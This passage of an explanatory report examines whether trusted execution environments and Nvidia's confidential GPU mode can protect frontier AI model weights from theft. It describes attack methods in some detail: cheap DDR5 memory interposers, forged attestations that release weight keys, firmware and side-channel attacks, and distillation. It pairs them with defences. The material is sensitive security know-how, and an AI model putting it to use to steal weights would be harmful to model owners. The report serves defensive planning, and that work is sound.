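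The step slowed from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds, a measured delay of 3.7 milliseconds that made it 2.41 times as long. Asad and Grunseid say the launches explain the whole mechanism, but their figure of 12 microseconds accounts for only about 60 percent of the delay. However, they call that figure a minimum, and they measured 31 microseconds on a system with eight GPUs.

The remedy works however long each launch takes. A programmer can record the whole series of launches as a CUDA graph, which the CPU then starts with a single command. With the graph, the step took 2.59 milliseconds in confidential mode and 2.50 without it, a slowdown of about 4 percent. Real serving software often can't record everything in one graph. In a test with vLLM, a widely used serving program, about 185 launches per step remained, and the GPU lost a third of its speed with eight requests at once. Asad and Grunseid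 estimate that larger batches would reduce that loss to about 15 percent.

### Beyond a single server

All these tests ran on one machine. Eight B200s have less than 1.5 terabytes of memory, and companies train their largest models on thousands of GPUs. Normally a GPU can send data straight to a GPU in another server, but Nvidia does not support this in confidential mode on Hopper or Blackwell. The data has to pass through both servers' CPUs and their slower encrypted channels. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows training, so their figure of 10 to 13 percent can't be extended to a full-scale training run.

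Nvidia's next GPU generation, Rubin, extends the boundary to a whole rack. According to Nvidia, the Vera Rubin NVL72 system combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected domain and runs at close to normal speed. A rack of that size could hold a much larger model without sending the model's traffic between servers.

### Closed models on other companies' machines

The clearest commercial use is to let customers run a model on their own premises without being able to copy it. Nvidia publishes a reference architecture for this, and its *Trust & Threat Model* describes encryption and key release that work much like those in the Anthropic and Pattern Labs design. The customer controls the prompts, the answers and the logs. Whoever operates the machines is trusted to keep them running but never receives unencrypted weights.

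Like that design, the architecture is vulnerable to flawed code inside the TEE and to compromised administrators of the key service. Nvidia's threat model also excludes side channels (clues such as timing or power use) and physical attacks. A customer who owns the building could carry out a physical attack, so this arrangement does not meet RAND's first condition.

Companies are nevertheless using the technology for proprietary weights. Nvidia says Dell and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, use it to protect model weights and business data on Blackwell GPUs at customers' sites. Deepgram, a speech-recognition company, does the same for its voice models with the security firm Fortanix. These vendor success stories show that AI companies will place valuable weights on such systems, but they are not tests of the protection.

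In October 2026 Nvidia added Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run them on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies or other businesses (Sina, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*, 2026). The model owner operates and verifies the whole machine, while the company that owns the hardware stays outside the trusted boundary. This arrangement resembles the one in the dispute over Anthropic's cloud hosts.

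Nvidia's features can't protect weights on other companies' chips, such as the Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium accelerators on which Anthropic also runs its models. A model owner has to check whether each of these chips can attest to its state, encrypt its connections and keep the host out of its memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon designed its Nitro servers to give its own operators no access to customers' data, and that a third party verified this. That design guards against cloud staff, but the accelerator still needs its own protection or a bridge to a TEE on the CPU.

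## Where the protection fails

### Physical access to the server

The encryption that protects a CPU TEE's main memory is weaker on current servers than it was on older PCs. Intel's earlier TEEs could protect only 512 megabytes, and raising that limit to a terabyte meant giving up two safeguards. The encryption is now deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The processor also can no longer check whether the data it reads back is the latest version.

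In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on deterministic memory encryption. They placed an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a DDR5 memory module and recorded the encrypted traffic. *Poster: TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) puts the cost at under $1,000 for a hobbyist with second-hand equipment, whereas earlier work had cited about $170,000. The researchers extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestations from fully updated Intel servers, and signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 servers. Intel's notice *TEE.fail* (2025) mentions two earlier interposer attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, on servers with the older DDR4 memory.

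With Intel's key, the researchers could sign attestations for any computer, even one without a TEE. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running GPU work outside any TEE, by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. The applications they tested accepted the report because nothing tied it to a particular virtual machine.

### What a forged attestation is worth

For model weights, the damage goes beyond the machine the attacker opened. Suppose a KMS releases the weight key to any genuine, up-to-date Intel chip that runs the approved loader. A thief who owns one such server can extract its attestation key at home, then sign a report containing the loader's hash and the thief's own public key. The signature is valid and the hash is on the approved list, so the KMS encrypts the weight key with the thief's public key, and the thief can decrypt it.

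The thief still needs a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to reach the KMS. But the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design lets the host store and handle the encrypted weights, on the assumption that they are useless without the key, so an administrator at the service provider could copy them without physical access to the server.

Sharing one key among many TEEs makes this worse. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret, a blockchain network whose nodes all keep the same master key in their enclaves. They obtained that key by breaking into a single node's enclave. An AI company would run the same risk if it let its TEEs share a weight key with one another to meet RAND's second condition at scale.

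### Defences against forgery

The KMS can release secrets only to chips on an approved list. Chuang and colleagues suggest that owners list the individual processors they know to be in secure places, which would prevent a thief from obtaining the secrets with a server at home.

Another option is to verify the server's location. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) combines the TEE's attestation with evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module, a separate security component, to show that both come from the same chassis in a trusted datacenter. A consortium of TEE operators, also called Proof of Cloud, cross-checks where its members' servers are.

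The KMS should accept the GPU's report only if it comes from the GPU attached to the virtual machine requesting the key. For example, the CPU's signed report could include that GPU's identity. This stops a thief from using a report borrowed from another GPU if the CPU's report is genuine, but a thief who can forge the CPU's report can put the borrowed GPU's identity in it. The owner therefore also needs a record of which GPU belongs to which server. The single-TEE design would be stronger, because the KMS would encrypt the weight key to the GPU itself and a thief with a forged CPU report would get only ciphertext. However, Nvidia's current system also depends on a TEE in the CPU.

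A client can verify a legitimate server's attestation and still encrypt its data to a malicious server. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection and found that none prevented this attack. Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp is among the affected products. Prompts are probably more exposed to the attack than weights. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the KMS encrypts the weight key to a public key inside the signed report, so a machine that merely relays the messages can't read the key.

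### An attack on approved machines

A list of known machines doesn't protect against someone who can open one of them. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (September 2026) presented an interposer, built from $159 of parts, that makes the memory silently discard chosen writes. The processor then reads old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, this let them start their own virtual machine and replace its recorded hash with that of a trusted one. The resulting report had a valid signature from a genuine machine, so a KMS would be unable to tell that the software was different.

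An attacker could also switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, copy its memory in plaintext and restore the original data. This works only under TDX's default memory setting. An optional, stronger setting prevents this attack but not the forged report.

The attacker has to control the host's software and visit the server once. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that installing the board takes minutes and that the rest of the attack happens in software. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and slowed the memory down, which made them easier to notice.

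Existing chips have no fix for TEE.fail. Intel told the researchers that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption engine, and AMD ruled out mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because it considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP.

### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel takes the same position as AMD on scope. Secret Labs, the company behind the Secret network, says the necessary access is "effectively impossible in a data center" because certified cloud providers control and monitor it. Defenders of the technology can add that RAND never expected it to work alone, since RAND's SL4 also requires guards and four independent layers of security.

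This reply is good against burglars but much weaker against an insider at the service provider. De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, administrators and contractors, along with tampering during delivery and access compelled by a government. Guards will let in a technician who replaces memory modules, because the job requires opening the server. Guards also offer little protection if the executives they work for order the theft, as in Habryka's scenario.

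The other layers help only if the provider can't switch them off and they cover the right things. For example, RAND's cap on outgoing data must also cover every encrypted copy of the weights, because the key that decrypts them is only a few dozen bytes, too small for any practical cap to catch.

A TEE still makes it harder for an insider to steal the weights. On an ordinary server, an administrator can copy them without touching the hardware. If the TEE's software is sound, an insider needs physical access to the hardware. Fewer people have that access, and an attack may leave behind a device for others to find. The model owner could reduce the risk further by having its own staff seal and inspect the racks. But Chuang and colleagues conclude that users "must ensure they trust their cloud", and confidential computing was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. A threat model for SL4 should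 therefore include physical attacks by the provider's staff, even if chip makers exclude them.

RAND's publications are inconsistent on physical protection. The 2024 report made it a condition and warned that the GPUs of the time lacked it. A later RAND guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats without comment a claim by Vaultody, a custodian of digital assets, that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". The guide also lists AMD's SEV and Intel's SGX and TDX as off-the-shelf solutions, although neither company claims that protection. The 2024 report is the better basis for SL4 planning.

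### Attacks without a memory interposer

Some attacks need no device on the memory bus. *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD's SEV-SNP that interferes with the processor's start-up, so some memory protections never take effect. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the machine) and have a plug-in device such as a graphics card. A malicious cloud host could arrange all of this.

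*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that researchers read and changed the memory of a confidential virtual machine in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they made a malicious virtual machine's attestation describe a harmless one. They ran the attack on one Zen 5 processor and consider the two previous generations potentially affected.

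AMD's threat model covers a hostile BIOS, and the company did issue a fix in this case. It lists new firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers the full platform update in December. A patch protects the weights only if the KMS also withholds keys from machines that haven't installed it.

### What researchers found in the GPU

Gu and colleagues examined six paths by which data travels between the CPU's TEE and an H100, looking for anything a hostile host could read or change on the way.

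| Path | What a hostile host can do |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's system processor | See which commands are active, and possibly reorder, repeat or drop them, but not read their contents |
| Memory transfers through that processor | Tell large transfers from small ones by their timing |
| Reports of memory errors | See when a new report arrives |
| Management of shared CPU and GPU memory | See and alter some queue data, though signatures should block altered commands |
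| Wiping of GPU memory | Read the wiping commands and tamper with the signal that the job is done |
| CUDA, which carries users' programs and data | Unknown |

Most of these findings concern metadata, from which an attacker might infer what the GPU is doing, and none demonstrates a theft of weights. But the unknown entry matters most to a model owner, because the weights travel by that path. Nvidia keeps the relevant CUDA software closed, so Gu and colleagues could only observe its calls to other software and reason about what it should encrypt.

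The researchers reported all their findings to Nvidia's security team, but their paper doesn't describe a reply. They recommend encrypting the exposed metadata and making the timing of transfers less revealing. Newer drivers have separate keys for memory wiping, but Nvidia had not yet used one of them.

The closed firmware also makes it hard to meet RAND's third condition, which requires audited code. Nvidia's signature shows that the firmware comes from Nvidia, but the model owner can't read the source or build it independently and compare the result with Nvidia's version. To audit the firmware, the owner would have to negotiate access to the source.

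Reading the weights directly from the H100's memory would be difficult, even though they are in plaintext there. Protective layers and dense connections surround the memory inside the chip's package. The memory also loses its contents without power, so the attacker would have to probe the chip while it is running. A state could practise on spare GPUs, but the CPU's TEE is an easier target. Nvidia's system passes the weights through that TEE first, and Gu and colleagues note that compromising it undermines the GPU's protection as well.

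### Side channels

A side channel reveals a secret through a by-product of the computation, such as its timing, power use or pattern of memory accesses. HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, extracted model weights from TEEs through patterns in the encrypted memory. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) describes an attack in which the host recovers weights by observing how the functions between a network's layers access memory.

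In April 2026, Intel responded to research in which a malicious host inferred data from confidential virtual machines through cache behaviour and timing. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the TEE can prevent this by following Intel's guidance. The model owner then has to make sure that its machine-learning libraries follow it, which adds to the audit.

Other researchers try to extract weights by measuring the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions. *Guess My Weight* (2026) applies such methods to weights stored as floating-point numbers, the format common in neural networks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (November 2026) argues that extracting weights by power analysis is harder than people think.

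Scale is one obstacle to extraction. Extracting a trillion weights would take about 32,000 years at one weight per second and less than 12 days at a million per second, but it may not be possible to speed up a method for small networks that much.

The key that encrypts the weights is a far smaller target than the weights themselves. *SKYFALL*, an attack on AMD processors from November 2026, lets a host recover data that a confidential virtual machine leaves behind in the processor's cache. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine this way, but they had modified the machine to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could use an existing technique instead of modifying the machine. AMD has issued a microcode fix. A weight key might leak in the same way while the TEE uses it.

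### Thefts that a TEE does not prevent

A TEE protects the code inside it from the host, but it doesn't fix flaws in that code. A flaw in the loader or in a machine-learning library could expose the weights. The trusted software that comes with the processor also has bugs. Intel released firmware updates for a flaw in the TDX module, the component that enforces the isolation. The flaw could let a privileged attacker gain further privileges and obtain protected information.

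Copies outside the TEE, such as training checkpoints, backups and the versions that researchers use for experiments, have no protection from it at all.

An attacker can also learn about a model from its answers. Researchers have worked out the weights of small networks from their outputs. For a large model, distillation is more practical: the attacker collects many answers and trains another model to imitate them. This produces an approximate copy of some of the model's abilities without giving the attacker the original weights. Encryption can't stop this because the customer must be able to read the answers. The owner can limit each account's queries, look for suspicious patterns of use and withhold extra details such as the probability of each word.

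### Stolen ciphertext

A thief can also copy the encrypted weights now and wait for a way to decrypt them. In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the thief could attack either the cipher that protects the weights or the public-key encryption that protects the data key on its way to the TEE. A hostile host can record the key exchange because it relays the messages.

The public-key encryption is the more exposed of the two, because a large quantum computer could break the methods in common use today. The US has published post-quantum standards to replace those methods, but switching to them would not protect an exchange that a host has already recorded.

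Attestation also depends on cryptography, so an attacker who broke the signature method behind attestation reports could forge them without opening a server. Replacing that method could be slow where the manufacturer has built it into the chip. Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography to its confidential computing products, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

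RAND's second condition has an advantage here that its report doesn't discuss. If the key never leaves the TEE, the host has no key exchange to record, except perhaps when the weights first arrive. The cipher on the weights still has to remain unbroken for as long as the weights are worth stealing, because a company can re-encrypt its own files with a better algorithm but not a copy that a thief already has.
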